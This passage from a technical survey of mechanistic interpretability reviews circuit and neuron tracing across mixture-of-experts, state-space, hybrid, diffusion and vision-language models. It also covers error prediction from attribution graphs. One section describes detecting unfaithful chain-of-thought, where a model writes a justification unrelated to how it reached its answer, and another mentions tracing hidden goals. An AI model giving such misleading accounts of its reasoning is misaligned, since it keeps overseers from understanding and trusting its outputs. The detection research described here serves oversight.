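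The same study gives a reason to expect neurons in these models to be easier to interpret. Neurons in dense models, which have no experts, almost never detected a specific two-word phrase, but in Gemma 4 26B-A4B, the best-matching neuron was active on the phrase in 20.1% of cases. Gemma has many more neurons, so each one can be more specialised.

### Experts that write to separate coordinates

*Mixture of Wide Experts* (Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) changes the mixture-of-experts architecture to make it easier to interpret. In a standard mixture-of-experts layer, every selected expert can write to every coordinate of the residual stream, and the layer adds their outputs. In a wide-expert layer, each expert reads the whole residual vector but writes to only one coordinate, which no other expert in that layer can change.

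The unit here is a coordinate of the MLP's output, not a hidden neuron. Such coordinates are arbitrary in an ordinary transformer, but this model's architecture allows each expert to write to only one of them, and rotating the residual stream would violate that restriction. The output coordinates therefore form a privileged basis, at least where the experts write to them.

Mankash and colleagues trained small 19-layer models on 10 billion tokens. Each layer of the wide-expert model had 768 experts with eight hidden neurons each, and the router selected 38 of them. They tested how readable the coordinates were by having a language model describe each one from some passages and then check the description on others. The score subtracts credit for descriptions that fit other coordinates equally well.

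| Model | Prediction loss | Readability of output coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 2.452 | 0.375 |
| Wide experts | 2.417 | 0.523 |
| Standard mixture of experts | 2.22 | 0.268 |

Features from a sparse autoencoder trained on the dense model scored 0.489, so the wide-expert model's own coordinates were about as readable and needed no auxiliary network. But the wide-expert model had a considerably higher loss than the standard mixture of experts, which used only 3.3% more computation per token.

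On the prompt "A right angle is 90", Mankash and colleagues traced four coordinates that support the answer "degrees". When they added the values of seven coordinates from this prompt to "A rectangle has four", the model's prediction changed from "sides" to "degrees". This single hand-picked example shows that the coordinates can steer an answer, but not that they account for it. The method also requires training a new model, so it cannot explain existing ones.

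### Paths through a recurrent state

A state-space model such as Mamba has no attention heads. Each layer keeps a state, a set of numbers that it updates at every token:

$$h_t = a_t \odot h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

In these formulas, $h_t$ is the state and not a neuron. The factor $a_t$ sets how much of the old state remains, $B_t$ determines how the layer writes the input $x_t$ into the state, and $C_t$ determines what it reads out. A short convolution first mixes each token's input with those of the few tokens before it. (The formulas leave out a term that passes $x_t$ directly to the output.)

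An attention head has a separate weight for every earlier token, but a state-space layer combines all earlier tokens in one state. To find one token's contribution, we have to follow it through every later update. If a token writes 2.0 into one entry of the state and 90% remains after each update, 2.0 × 0.9³ = 1.46 is left three tokens later. Its contribution to the output is 1.46 times the matching entry of $C_t$. The same layer can store a name at one token and retrieve it at another, so a node in the path needs both a layer and a token position.

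Holding $a_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ fixed at their actual values would make each contribution easy to calculate, but it would ignore how the input affects all three, as freezing attention weights does for attention.

Mamba also has no separate MLP layers, so it has no direct equivalent of the neurons defined in the first section. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compared the neurons of Pythia-160M, a transformer, with the closest equivalent in Mamba-130m and found almost no matching pairs. Sparse autoencoder features matched much better. The correlation between a Pythia feature and its best match averaged 0.74 in Mamba and 0.76 in a second Pythia model with a different random seed. Architecture may not be the only reason the neurons failed to match, since an earlier comparison between transformers found matches for only 1–5% of neurons.

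The first circuit studies of Mamba therefore traced larger units. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) used the name-completion task on the 48-layer Mamba-370m. In one prompt, the friends Isaac, Lucas and Lauren go to an office, and then Lauren and Isaac give someone a necklace. The model has to name the recipient, Lucas.

One adaptation of attribution patching scores the connections between layers. It keeps a separate score for each token, whereas the usual score for a connection is a total over all tokens.

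Layer 39 stood out in several tests. In one, researchers stopped every layer from passing task-relevant information between tokens, then restored layers one by one until accuracy reached about 90%. Every set of restored layers included layers 15 and 39. Layer 0 had looked important when researchers ablated whole layers, but 82% of the sets did not include it, so it probably works on each token separately.

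Further patching showed that layer 39's convolution shifts each name forward by one token, so the layer stores the information about "Lucas" at the following word, "and". The layer then passes the relevant information to the last token, where the model gives its answer. When Ensign and Garriga-Alonso subtracted one name's average vector from the layer's input and added another's, the model favoured the new name in more than 95% of cases.

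The circuit is still incomplete because Ensign and Garriga-Alonso did not establish what the layers before layer 39 do with the names or how later layers turn the result into an answer.

Wang and colleagues found the same shift in Mamba-130m on a different task, induction, in which the model sees A followed by B and should predict B when A appears again. They used path patching, which replaces the information along one route with its value from a counterfactual input and holds other routes fixed. The most important state was in layer 17. The convolution combined information about A and B and wrote it into the state at the token after B.

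When token B follows token A in a transformer, one attention head typically marks B with A, and a second head uses this mark to find B when A reappears. Mamba does something similar with a convolution and a state. Neither study could explain why Mamba waits one more token before storing the information. Wang and colleagues traced states and convolution inputs, not neurons or heads.

Later work suggests caution about small circuits in these models. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) tested circuits of sparse autoencoder features in Mamba. The circuits scored 0.72 for necessity but only 0.58 for sufficiency, so no single circuit accounted for the behaviour. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) reports that more than one circuit can fit the same behaviour in Mamba-2, a newer version.

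### Models that combine attention and recurrence

Many newer models keep a few attention layers and use recurrent layers for the rest. *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (2025) ablated layers and heads in two such models, RecurrentGemma and Jamba, and concluded that only the attention layers retrieve information from earlier in the text.

In *The Key Handoff*, Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026) found that this is not true of every hybrid. They gave models lists of facts such as "the ball belongs to Alice" and "Alice is in the office", then asked where the ball was. To answer, the model has to find "Alice" and use the name as a key to look up the place.

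They copied the residual vector at the last token of this prompt into a second prompt, where Alice is in the garden. If the model then favours "office", the vector already contained the answer. If it favours "garden", the vector contained the key, and later layers used it to look up Alice in the second prompt. They included a third place to test whether the vector contained only the fact's position in the list.

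In the hybrid Nemotron-H, the effect of the key grew until layer 40, the last attention layer. For vectors copied after that layer, the effect disappeared and the model favoured "office". Attention accounted for 95% of the conversion from key to answer, although only four of the 28 layers that mix tokens use attention. Eight heads in layer 40 reproduced almost all of the key's effect. Swapping the outputs of earlier recurrent layers changed which person the heads looked up, so those layers helped carry the key to layer 40.

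Kale and colleagues then tested the recurrent layers after the last attention layer. They replaced these layers' memories with those from a prompt in which Alice and Bob had swapped places. In Nemotron-H, this multiplied the odds of Alice's new place against her old one by 2.7. Four of the seven hybrids showed such an effect, with factors from 1.3 to 2.7.

The exchange usually did not change the model's top answer, because the last attention layer had already put the original answer well ahead. When Kale and colleagues skipped that layer's update at the last token, the new place became the top answer in an additional 22% of Nemotron-H's cases. An ablation can therefore miss a second route when the first is much stronger.

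Both studies tested RecurrentGemma-9B, one of the three hybrids without the effect, so the earlier conclusion may hold for that model but not in general. RecurrentGemma's recurrent memory cannot be searched by key as Mamba-2's can, but this does not explain why the other two hybrids lacked the effect, since both use Mamba-2 layers.

The units in these experiments were residual vectors, layer outputs, attention heads and memories. Nemotron-H also has 24 layers that do not mix tokens, whose neurons could be further steps in the path.

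### Circuits before and after conversion to masked diffusion

A masked-diffusion language model starts with blanks for the missing words and fills them in over several steps. Each step refines the result of the last, as in image diffusion models. The model can use words on both sides of a blank. A circuit therefore depends on which blank we explain, the step, and the other words the model has already filled in.

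*Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) compares models before and after conversion from next-word prediction to masked diffusion. It covers two pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters each: Qwen2.5 with Dream, and LLaMA-2 with DiffuLLaMA. Each converted model started from the weights of the original.

Two of the tasks, completing a name and giving a year later than a stated one, depend mostly on earlier text. The other two require more planning or context. In Countdown, the model combines given numbers to reach a target, and in infilling, it supplies a missing phrase between two pieces of text.

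Kong and colleagues traced edges between attention heads and whole MLP blocks, using attribution patching with integrated gradients. For the diffusion models, the actual and counterfactual inputs had the same blanks and step schedule and differed only in the visible words, which kept the effect of the blanks out of the comparison. The team averaged over 500 examples that both models in a pair answered correctly and kept the 1,000 strongest edges in each model.

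The overlap in the table is the number of edges that two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. The last two columns give the circuit's average layer, weighted by attribution.

| Task | Models | Edge overlap | Average layer before | Average layer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Qwen2.5 and Dream | 0.193 | 17.5 | 20.4 |
| Names | LLaMA-2 and DiffuLLaMA | 0.088 | 18.2 | 19.8 |
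| Later year | Qwen2.5 and Dream | 0.290 | 18.7 | 14.4 |
| Later year | LLaMA-2 and DiffuLLaMA | 0.054 | 17.3 | 11.7 |
| Countdown | Qwen2.5 and Dream | 0.008 | 16.5 | 4.8 |
| Countdown | LLaMA-2 and DiffuLLaMA | 0.032 | 17.1 | 5.3 |
| Infilling | Qwen2.5 and Dream | 0.225 | 13.7 | 3.8 |
| Infilling | LLaMA-2 and DiffuLLaMA | 0.018 | 13.1 | 3.9 |

An overlap of 0.193 means that the two circuits share about 320 of their 1,000 edges, while 0.008 means only about 16. When Kong and colleagues ablated the shared edges for name completion, accuracy fell to 28.1%. It stayed at 92.4% when they ablated the same number of randomly chosen edges that were not shared.

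They concluded that conversion preserves more of the original computation in the first two tasks and reorganises it in the other two. The shift to earlier layers supports this much better than the overlap does. In the Qwen pair, infilling has a higher overlap than name completion, although the infilling circuit moved by about ten layers.

The overlap depends on the cut-off of 1,000 edges, which is another reason not to rely on it. Kong and colleagues chose this cut-off to make all the circuits the same size, and they stress that the result is not a complete circuit or the smallest faithful one. When they tried cut-offs from 50 to 1,000, the shift to earlier layers remained for Countdown and infilling, but the shared edges and the overlap changed. They make no claim about larger circuits.

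The examples are also selective. Both models in a pair solved only about 20% of the Countdown problems, so the circuits may not represent how the models approach the rest. Conversion simultaneously changes the training objective, the data and how the model generates text, so the comparison cannot show which of these altered the circuit.

Kong and colleagues also describe "neurons" in the first five layers, but these are coordinates of the residual stream, which they interpret only in broad categories. They did not trace the MLPs' hidden units. Comparing neurons should be easier here than between most pairs of models, because each converted model inherits its neurons from the original. Researchers could compare a neuron's score before and after conversion without having to find its counterpart, though they would still have to choose which denoising steps to include.

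## Whole tasks and long answers

A path explains one output on one prompt, but researchers often want to know how a model handles a whole task or writes an answer hundreds of tokens long. To study a task, they combine neuron scores over many prompts, which hides their differences. To study a long answer, they trace several tokens or steps separately, which makes it hard to work out how the resulting graphs connect.

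### Combining scores over positions and prompts

A neuron has a score at every token position of every prompt, and a task-level ranking needs one number per neuron. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, which keeps only a neuron's highest score in each prompt, adds up these scores over the prompts:

$$S = \sum_q P_q\,\max_i s_i(q)$$

Here $s_i(q)$ is the neuron's activation times its gradient at position $i$ of prompt $q$, and $P_q$ is the probability the model assigns to the right answer.

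Suppose a neuron's scores at three positions are 0.5, −0.6 and 0. The maximum is 0.5, so the neuron counts as helpful, even though the scores sum to −0.1 and its overall effect may be slightly harmful. Taking the maximum also discards the position where the neuron acts, which is needed to construct a path. The weight $P_q$ makes a prompt that the model answers with 90% confidence count nine times as much as one it answers with 10%, so the ranking mostly reflects prompts that the model gets right.

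The researchers scored neurons on multiple-choice questions about daily life in 16 countries. To remove neurons that only help answer multiple-choice questions, they subtracted each neuron's score on prompts that listed the options without the question. They also dropped neurons that scored highly on simple reading questions whose answer was a country's name. Their "neurons" include the gate values of MLP neurons and the coordinates of attention queries, keys and values.

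The neurons were chosen using questions about food, work and sport, then masked while the models answered questions about education, family and holidays. The table gives accuracy in percent for two of the six models. Guessing would give 25% on the cultural questions and 20% on the general ones.

| Model | Questions | Intact | Chosen neurons masked | Random neurons masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | cultural | 64.2 | 37.9 | 63.6 |
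| Gemma 3 12B | general common sense | 79.7 | 75.1 | 79.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | cultural | 60.2 | 32.2 | 57.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | general common sense | 76.7 | 52.0 | 72.8 |

In Gemma, the damage was mostly limited to cultural questions. In Llama, the same procedure selected neurons that matter much more widely.

The top-ranked unit in Gemma had a positive score on only 29% of the prompts that the model answered with more than 50% confidence. The researchers concluded that the unit helps with particular pieces of cultural knowledge and does not act as a general signal for cultural questions, which would not be clear from the ranking alone.

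### Neurons for a whole task

*Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* uses a simple average over prompts. It covers seven models and seven tasks: Chinese, US and Swiss law, mathematics, medicine, physical common sense and translation. For each task, the researchers set the top 0.5% of neurons to zero and tested the model on new prompts. In Qwen3-14B, accuracy on Chinese law fell from 68.4% to 0.1%, but only to 66.5% when they zeroed random neurons.

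The size of this drop is a reason for caution. On the two-option test of physical common sense, Qwen3-14B fell from 87.5% to 0.8%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so the model had probably stopped giving valid answers. The baselines have problems too. Zeroing random neurons raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on US law from 20.0% to 46.6%, so the intact model's score may not reflect what it knows about law.

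The number of selected neurons common to all seven tasks ranged from none of 1,305 in GPT-OSS-20B to 2,055 of 5,570 in Llama 3.1 8B. In several models, zeroing the neurons selected for one task also damaged nearly every other task. When the researchers left the common neurons intact, the damage was mostly limited to the task whose neurons they zeroed. The remaining neurons could still be specific to a benchmark's answer format rather than its subject.

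*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of counterfactual inputs, which avoid much of this problem because both inputs have the same format. One pair contains the sums 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. Another describes a calm lake, which reflects sunlight, and ploughed earth, which absorbs it. The study covers six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters and 46 tasks in language and in formal, social and physical reasoning.

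For each task, Han and colleagues kept the top 0.1% of neurons by attribution patching. These sets overlapped by 12.9% on average for tasks in the same domain and by 3.0% for tasks in different domains. They then replaced one task's neurons with their counterfactual values and tested the model on another task. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on average when the two tasks shared a domain and by 2.5% when they didn't. The separation was clearest for language, where the figures were 20.4% and less than 0.5%, and weaker for social reasoning, at 7.9% and 2.0%.

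Tasks in one domain also share vocabulary, which could explain some of the overlap. GPT-2, which could not do the reasoning tasks, separated language from the three kinds of reasoning but did not separate those three from one another. This suggests that vocabulary alone does not create the finer divisions, although GPT-2 differs from the other models in many other ways. Han and colleagues found that neuron overlap still carried information about the domains after they controlled for similarity between prompts.

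### The same task at different points in training

A set of task neurons describes one version of a model. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* follows subject–verb agreement through the training of Pythia-1b and ten versions of Pythia-410m with different random seeds.

Pythia-1b chose the right verb for both the singular and the plural sentence in 99.0% of pairs after 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, and in 94.8% at the end of training. The circuit changed much more than the accuracy. At first, two heads in layer 15 carried the subject's number to the verb, but by step 18,000 a head in layer 13 had become the most important. Path patching showed that neurons that had sent information through one of the layer-15 heads gradually switched to the layer-13 head.

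The researchers also estimated how many neurons at the subject's position they needed to produce at least half of the effect, both when ablating the neurons and when giving them counterfactual values. This number tended to fall during training, but not steadily. In Pythia-1b, it was 42 at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. In two of the smaller models, it rose sharply after spikes in the training loss.

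The final circuit in Pythia-1b, which was selected partly by hand, has 18 neurons and also includes the layer-13 head. Mean ablation of this circuit removed 78% of the preference for the right verb, and setting it to counterfactual values moved the preference 83% of the way to the other verb. On sentences from Wikipedia, the figures were 73% and 82%. The circuit was deliberately limited to one route, and one of the layer-15 heads still carries some of the information.

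### When one task has several circuits

Averaging scores over prompts assumes that the model solves all of them in the same way. Suppose the model uses a chain from neuron $a$ to neuron $b$ on half the prompts, and a separate chain from $c$ to $d$ on the other half. Each chain fails if either of its neurons is missing.

| Neuron | Score on the first half | Score on the second half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
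| $a$ | 1.0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| $b$ | 0.8 | 0 | 0.40 |
| $c$ | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| $d$ | 0 | 0.7 | 0.35 |

A circuit made of the two neurons with the highest averages contains $a$ and $c$. No prompt uses this pair, and the circuit works on none of them. A circuit of all four neurons works on every prompt, but no prompt uses all four. Its faithfulness score under ablation would be perfect, so the score would not show that it is two circuits.

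Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this by mixing two tasks on purpose. One was addition. The other was entity binding, in which the model reads that a key is in box D and a rose is in box C, and then has to say what box D contains. They traced edges between attention heads and MLP blocks, not neurons, and kept the top 5%. The results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were:

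| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixture is at least as faithful as the separate circuits. But 55% of its edges are shared only with the entity-binding circuit, 15% only with the addition circuit, 28% with both and 2% with neither. Across all the mixtures, models and scoring methods tested, 88–99% of the mixture circuit's edges were also in at least one of the separate circuits.

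Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They varied the wording, complexity or subject of the prompts, found a circuit for each variant, and tested it on the other variants. In 43 of 136 pairs of variants, each circuit worked on the other's prompts. In 86 pairs only one did, and in 7 neither did. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for retrieving the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts but only 0.27 when the model had to retrieve the eighth item.

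Their remedy is to group the prompts before averaging. They record which edges matter most for each prompt, cluster prompts with similar edges using a standard algorithm, and find a circuit for each group. This separated mixed tasks completely. In the seven pairs where neither circuit worked on the other's prompts, it also separated most of the two variants' prompts, but the resulting circuits clearly divided the variants in only four pairs. For the other 129 pairs, the groups were not consistently better than random ones. The grouping also relies on the same attribution scores as the circuits, and for variants of one task Rai and colleagues had to specify the number of groups in advance.

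### Tracing through the model's own text

In a long answer, every token the model writes becomes part of its input. Suppose the model writes "5 + 9 = 14" and then "14 + 7 = 21". A graph for "21" may end at the token "14", as if "14" had been part of the question, and leave out how the model calculated it.

Dai, Long and colleagues (2025), in *GraphGhost*, a different team from the one that found knowledge neurons, solve this by tracing repeatedly:

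1. Trace the final answer back to the tokens that contributed to it.
2. For each of these tokens that the model wrote itself, trace back again.
3. Repeat until only tokens from the question remain, then merge all the graphs.

The method uses transcoder features to trace each token, but a node in the merged graph is a token at a particular layer. The merged graph for one answer shows only whether a connection exists. A second graph, for a whole dataset, adds up connection strengths over many answers. It treats every occurrence of a token at the same layer as one node, so it doesn't distinguish a "2" that the model adds from a "2" that it multiplies. Processing one answer takes between half an hour and three hours on an H200 GPU, even though the largest models in the study have only about 8 billion parameters.

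Joining the graphs doesn't give the effect of an early neuron on the final answer, because choosing a token is as abrupt as a router's choice of experts. Suppose "14" has a logit of 5.0, its closest competitor has 4.0, and the model always writes the top token. Ablating a neuron that adds 0.8 to the logit of "14" leaves the text unchanged, but ablating one that adds 1.2 changes the token and possibly everything after it. Early neurons can also affect later tokens without changing the text, since attention heads use the internal vectors at earlier positions. A complete test would have to separate these two effects, for example by ablating a neuron once with the text held fixed and once with the model generating freely.

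### Predicting errors from a graph of each step

Another option is building one graph for each step of the written reasoning. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2026) used such graphs to predict whether a step is wrong. The study tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on arithmetic, logical expressions with "and", "or" and "not", and GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems.

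At the last token of each step, Zhao and colleagues traced up to ten likely next tokens back through at most 4,096 transcoder features. They pruned the graph to the parts responsible for about 80% of the influence and summarised it as a list of numbers, such as how many features were active in each layer, how strong they were and how densely they were connected. A classifier made of many small decision trees then used these numbers to predict whether the step was wrong. A larger language model labelled the steps as right or wrong, and for arithmetic and logic the labels also had to match a program's results. The researchers discarded everything after the first mistake, because it is unclear how to judge a correct calculation that starts from a wrong number.

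The scores below give the probability, in percent, that a wrong step ranks as more suspicious than a correct one, so 50 is chance.

| Task | Share of steps that are wrong | Graph classifier | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 92.47 | 76.45 |
| Logic | 0.2% | 75.87 | 58.81 |
| GSM8K | 6.6% | 70.17 | 62.55 |

The best other method always used the model's output scores. Classifiers trained on the model's average hidden activations scored only 53 to 56.

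Even a score of 92.47 is too low for a practical error detector when errors are so rare. Catching 95% of the wrong arithmetic steps meant flagging 37.09% of the correct ones. In 10,000 steps containing 120 errors, the classifier would catch 114 of the errors and raise about 3,660 false alarms. It also transferred poorly between tasks. After training on arithmetic, it scored 57.04 on GSM8K, below the best other method. Training on all three tasks together recovered most of the lost performance.

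The shape of the graph contributed less to the arithmetic score than the statistics on individual features did. The score fell from 92.47 to 90.89 without the numbers that describe the graph's connections, and to 88.31 without the feature statistics.

A graph built at the end of a step explains the next token. By then, any wrong number is already in the text, so the classifier may partly be detecting how the model reacts to a mistake rather than how it made one. When Zhao and colleagues built the graph just before the step, the score fell to 85.95 on arithmetic and 68.66 on logic but stayed about the same on GSM8K.

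Changing a single feature corrected two errors. In one, the model had to calculate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). After finding 5 + 9 = 14, it multiplied by 7 too early. The graph contained an unusually active multiplication feature in the last layer, and setting it to zero led the model to add 7 first and reach the right answer, 147. The feature therefore mattered in that case, but two examples are too few to establish how often such a repair would work.

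### Comparing graphs with the written reasoning

A model may reach an answer and then write a justification that has little to do with how it got there. In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) try to detect this by comparing graphs with the written reasoning.

To save memory, they trace only a few tokens in each sentence, looking for those where the model was uncertain and where a different token would have changed the rest of the sentence or what followed. A small neural network turns each sentence's graph into a vector. A second vector comes from the model's layer 15 activations, averaged over the sentence. For each kind of vector, they build a graph of the whole answer, linking sentences by order and similarity. The distance between these two graphs is the mismatch score.

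They used human-labelled answers that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave to four sets of questions. The table gives accuracy in percent and includes Zhao and colleagues' method, retrained for this purpose.

| Questions | Shen and colleagues | Best other method | Zhao and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 69.0 | 57.5 | out of memory |
| Facts | 78.0 | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| Mathematics | 77.0 | 73.7 | 63.0 |
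| Biology | 78.0 | 70.2 | out of memory |

Selecting tokens reduced peak memory by 48–55% compared with Zhao and colleagues' method, which traces every token and ran out of memory on an 80-gigabyte GPU.

The detector's accuracy does not show that the distance measures a real mismatch. Shen and colleagues trained the detector to give small distances to answers people had labelled faithful and large distances to the rest, and those labels depend on signs visible in the text. The vectors for the written reasoning also come from the model's activations, so both sides of the comparison are internal to the model.

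### Testing whether a model plans ahead

An early part of an answer may depend on a word that the model has not yet written. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) defines planning by two causal effects. In forward planning, an internal representation of a future word causes the model to write that word later. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write a suitable lead-up to that word. Finding a future word in the model's activations is not enough to show planning, because the model might not use that information.

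One study tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In one task, the model continues "Someone who handles financial records is". The right next word is "an" because "accountant" should follow. The 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right, while the two smallest models always produced "a".

The graphs contained transcoder features for "accountant" before the model had written the article. The probability of "an" fell when Hanna and Ameisen set such features to zero, and rose when they multiplied them by five in cases where the model had failed. The changes had almost no effect when the right article was "a", the more common one. The effect on "an" was much weaker when they froze all the other features, so the planned word acts largely through features that choose between "a" and "an".

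Rhyming couplets require a longer plan. The largest model found a proper rhyme for about 60% of first lines. At the end of the first line, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for that line's rhyme and strengthened the features for a different rhyme. The model then ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning.

To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from the second lines written with and without this change, then had the model complete both versions while still steering it towards the new rhyme. If the model had prepared for that rhyme while writing the line with the change, it should have reached the rhyme more often from that line. It succeeded about equally often with both, so the test showed no sign of strong backward planning. This test separates the two routes described above because it changes the text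 while keeping the feature intervention the same.

Some features seemed to be involved in planning a few words ahead. For example, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". Adding such features to simple stories sometimes made the larger models write a whole fitting phrase, but few outputs were coherent, contained the feature's word and led up to it properly.

These experiments used a single word as the target, either the article or the rhyme. A refusal or a hidden goal may have no single word to target. For these cases, Hanna and Ameisen suggest finding a direction in the model's activations that represents the behaviour and tracing back from it, but they note that few researchers have tried this. Storage is another obstacle, since even for their short prompts they recommend 3 terabytes of disk space for the models, transcoders and graphs.

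## Models that read or generate images together with text

The study that traced neuron paths in image classifiers left generative models to future work. Other researchers have since traced paths in vision-language models, which read an image and answer in words, and in diffusion transformers, which turn a written prompt into an image. Most of this later work uses transcoder features, rather than neurons, as the steps of a path.

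### From patches to words

Gemma-3-4b-it, a small open model from Google, consists of an image encoder and a 34-layer language model. The encoder, a vision transformer called SigLIP, cuts an image of 896 × 896 pixels into 4,096 patches, passes them through its layers and pools the results into 256 vectors. These vectors, called image tokens, enter the language model alongside the text tokens.

In the language model, a path can cross from image tokens to text tokens only through an attention head. Suppose the input is a photo of Mars followed by "This is the planet". A neuron at an image token may detect a round red shape, but it can affect the next word only if an attention head carries its output to a text token.

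Information may pass from image to text through several heads at once, so *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses a regression to estimate the contributions of many heads together. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) ablates the heads that contribute most. With 20 heads ablated, the share of captions that another model judged accurate fell from 83% to 66%, but accuracy on questions about images stayed at 68%. With five or ten heads ablated, accuracy on the questions rose to 72%.

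### Circuit tracing in Gemma

Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that developed ACE, were the first to trace feature circuits through a vision-language model, in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*. They trained a transcoder for each of the 34 MLPs in Gemma's language model, using plain text, captioned images and questions about images. Each transcoder had about 164,000 features and kept the 48 strongest at each token. The attribution graphs follow Ameisen and colleagues' method for text, with frozen attention weights, but start from image tokens as well as words.

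Images make these graphs much larger. With 48 active features at each of 256 image tokens in each of 34 layers, a single image activates about 418,000 features, while a ten-token prompt adds only about 16,000. A graph of Gemma's own neurons would have 89 million candidate nodes for the image alone. Yang and colleagues kept at most 7,500 features per graph, and pruning usually left fewer than 2,000. Tracing a simple question took 20 minutes on one H100 GPU, but finding out what each of about 1,000 features responds to took 20 GPU-hours.

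Features that are active on images are also harder to name. For a feature in text, researchers can read the words that activate it, but an image token has no entry in the vocabulary. Yang and colleagues combined the attention weights from the encoder's last layers into maps of the regions that each image token draws on. The maps sometimes missed the relevant region. Collecting 20 to 100 similar images from the internet for each traced image helped. With 30 photos of sea otters, for example, the features in a sea otter graph became much easier to interpret. One feature also responded to sea lions, and another to animals with "sea" in their names, such as sea urchins and sea slugs.

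Human experts then grouped the features and drew the final circuits. In the Mars circuit, features for how planets look led to a feature that responds to both the word "Mars" and the planet's appearance. Such combined features mostly appeared from about layer 20 onward. The planet features also activated features for space shuttles, although the picture showed no shuttle.

To test the circuit, Yang and colleagues suppressed the visual features for Mars and activated those they had found in a graph for Earth, which changed the output to Earth. Swapping features avoids a problem with counterfactual images. Replacing Mars with Earth in a photo alters many patches, and attention inside the encoder can spread the change to the rest, whereas changing "parents" to "parent" in text alters one token. *V-SEAM* (2025) instead makes edits that target a particular kind of meaning. It finds that two vision-language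 models connect image and text information about objects in earlier layers than they do for attributes or relations.

In the Mars test, Yang and colleagues intervened in the replacement model, which has transcoders in place of the MLPs, and judged the results by inspection. The test therefore supports the circuit only as an account of the replacement model, and the original Gemma may work differently.

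Another graph covers a picture of a hand with six fingers, for which Gemma outputs a count of five. The logit for "6" was no higher than those for unrelated digits such as 7 or 1. In the graph, the image activated features for the look of a hand and for the number five, which led directly to the answer "5". Yang and colleagues found no feature for six, although Gemma has features for groups of three objects. The encoder may have failed to represent the extra finger, or the language model may have failed to use that information. The graph cannot distinguish these explanations because it starts at the encoder's output.

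### Visual grounding and hallucination

Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, studied the same Gemma model. They wanted to know which image patches support a particular word in a caption. With $f_i$ a feature's activation at a patch, $d_i$ its output vector and $h$ the output of the MLP, the patch's score is

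$$S = \sum_{\text{layers}} \sum_i f_i \left(d_i \cdot \frac{\partial y}{\partial h}\right)$$

where $y$ is the word's logit. They removed the ten patches with the highest scores and measured how much the word's probability fell. In their examples, patches chosen with transcoders had a larger effect than patches chosen with sparse autoencoders.

This comparison is weak evidence that transcoders explain the model better. The score adds up all the features at a patch, so with perfect reconstruction both methods would give the MLP's output times the gradient, apart from constant bias terms. The difference in their rankings must therefore come from the bias terms and reconstruction errors. Both methods left about 5% of the variance unexplained. A clearer advantage of transcoders is that researchers can use them to trace connections between features through the MLPs.

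As a control, Damianos and colleagues paired questions such as "What is 20 + 30?" with unrelated photos. Removing the highest-scoring patches had almost no effect on the answer, and the graphs contained few connections from the image. The method therefore does not find visual evidence for every answer.

They also tested whether the shape of a graph can be used to detect a hallucination. They used 150 of Gemma's answers to questions from HaloQuest, a hallucination benchmark. GPT-5 had labelled 100 of these answers as hallucinated. Paths in the hallucinated answers spanned slightly fewer tokens on average (64.5 compared with 69.6), and the strongest feature had a slightly larger share of the total activation. A classifier using five such measures ranked a hallucinated answer above a correct one 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This modest result may partly reflect the length of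 the questions and answers, which affects how many tokens a path can span.

Neither Gemma study traces computation inside the image encoder. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders for two image encoders from CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Replacing the MLPs with transcoders preserved accuracy mainly in the later layers, or when the replacement affected only the class token, a special token that summarises the whole image. Keeping the contributions of four of the 12 layers to the final representation recovered the original accuracy.

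This does not yet trace a path from pixels to words. Chatzoudis and colleagues attribute the result to whole layers, not to individual features. The class token was also the easiest to replace, but Gemma's language model receives the patch tokens.

### Neurons and longer routes

Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026), in *From Heads to Neurons*, trace short paths from an attention head through one of the model's own neurons to the answer. They first find the heads that matter most for a task by replacing each head's output with the average output of the other heads in its layer. They then measure each neuron's direct contribution to the answer at the last token of the prompt, and score the neuron by how much this contribution falls when they replace the important heads. If a neuron contributes 0.5 normally and 0.1 when they replace a certain head, it scores 0.4 for that head.

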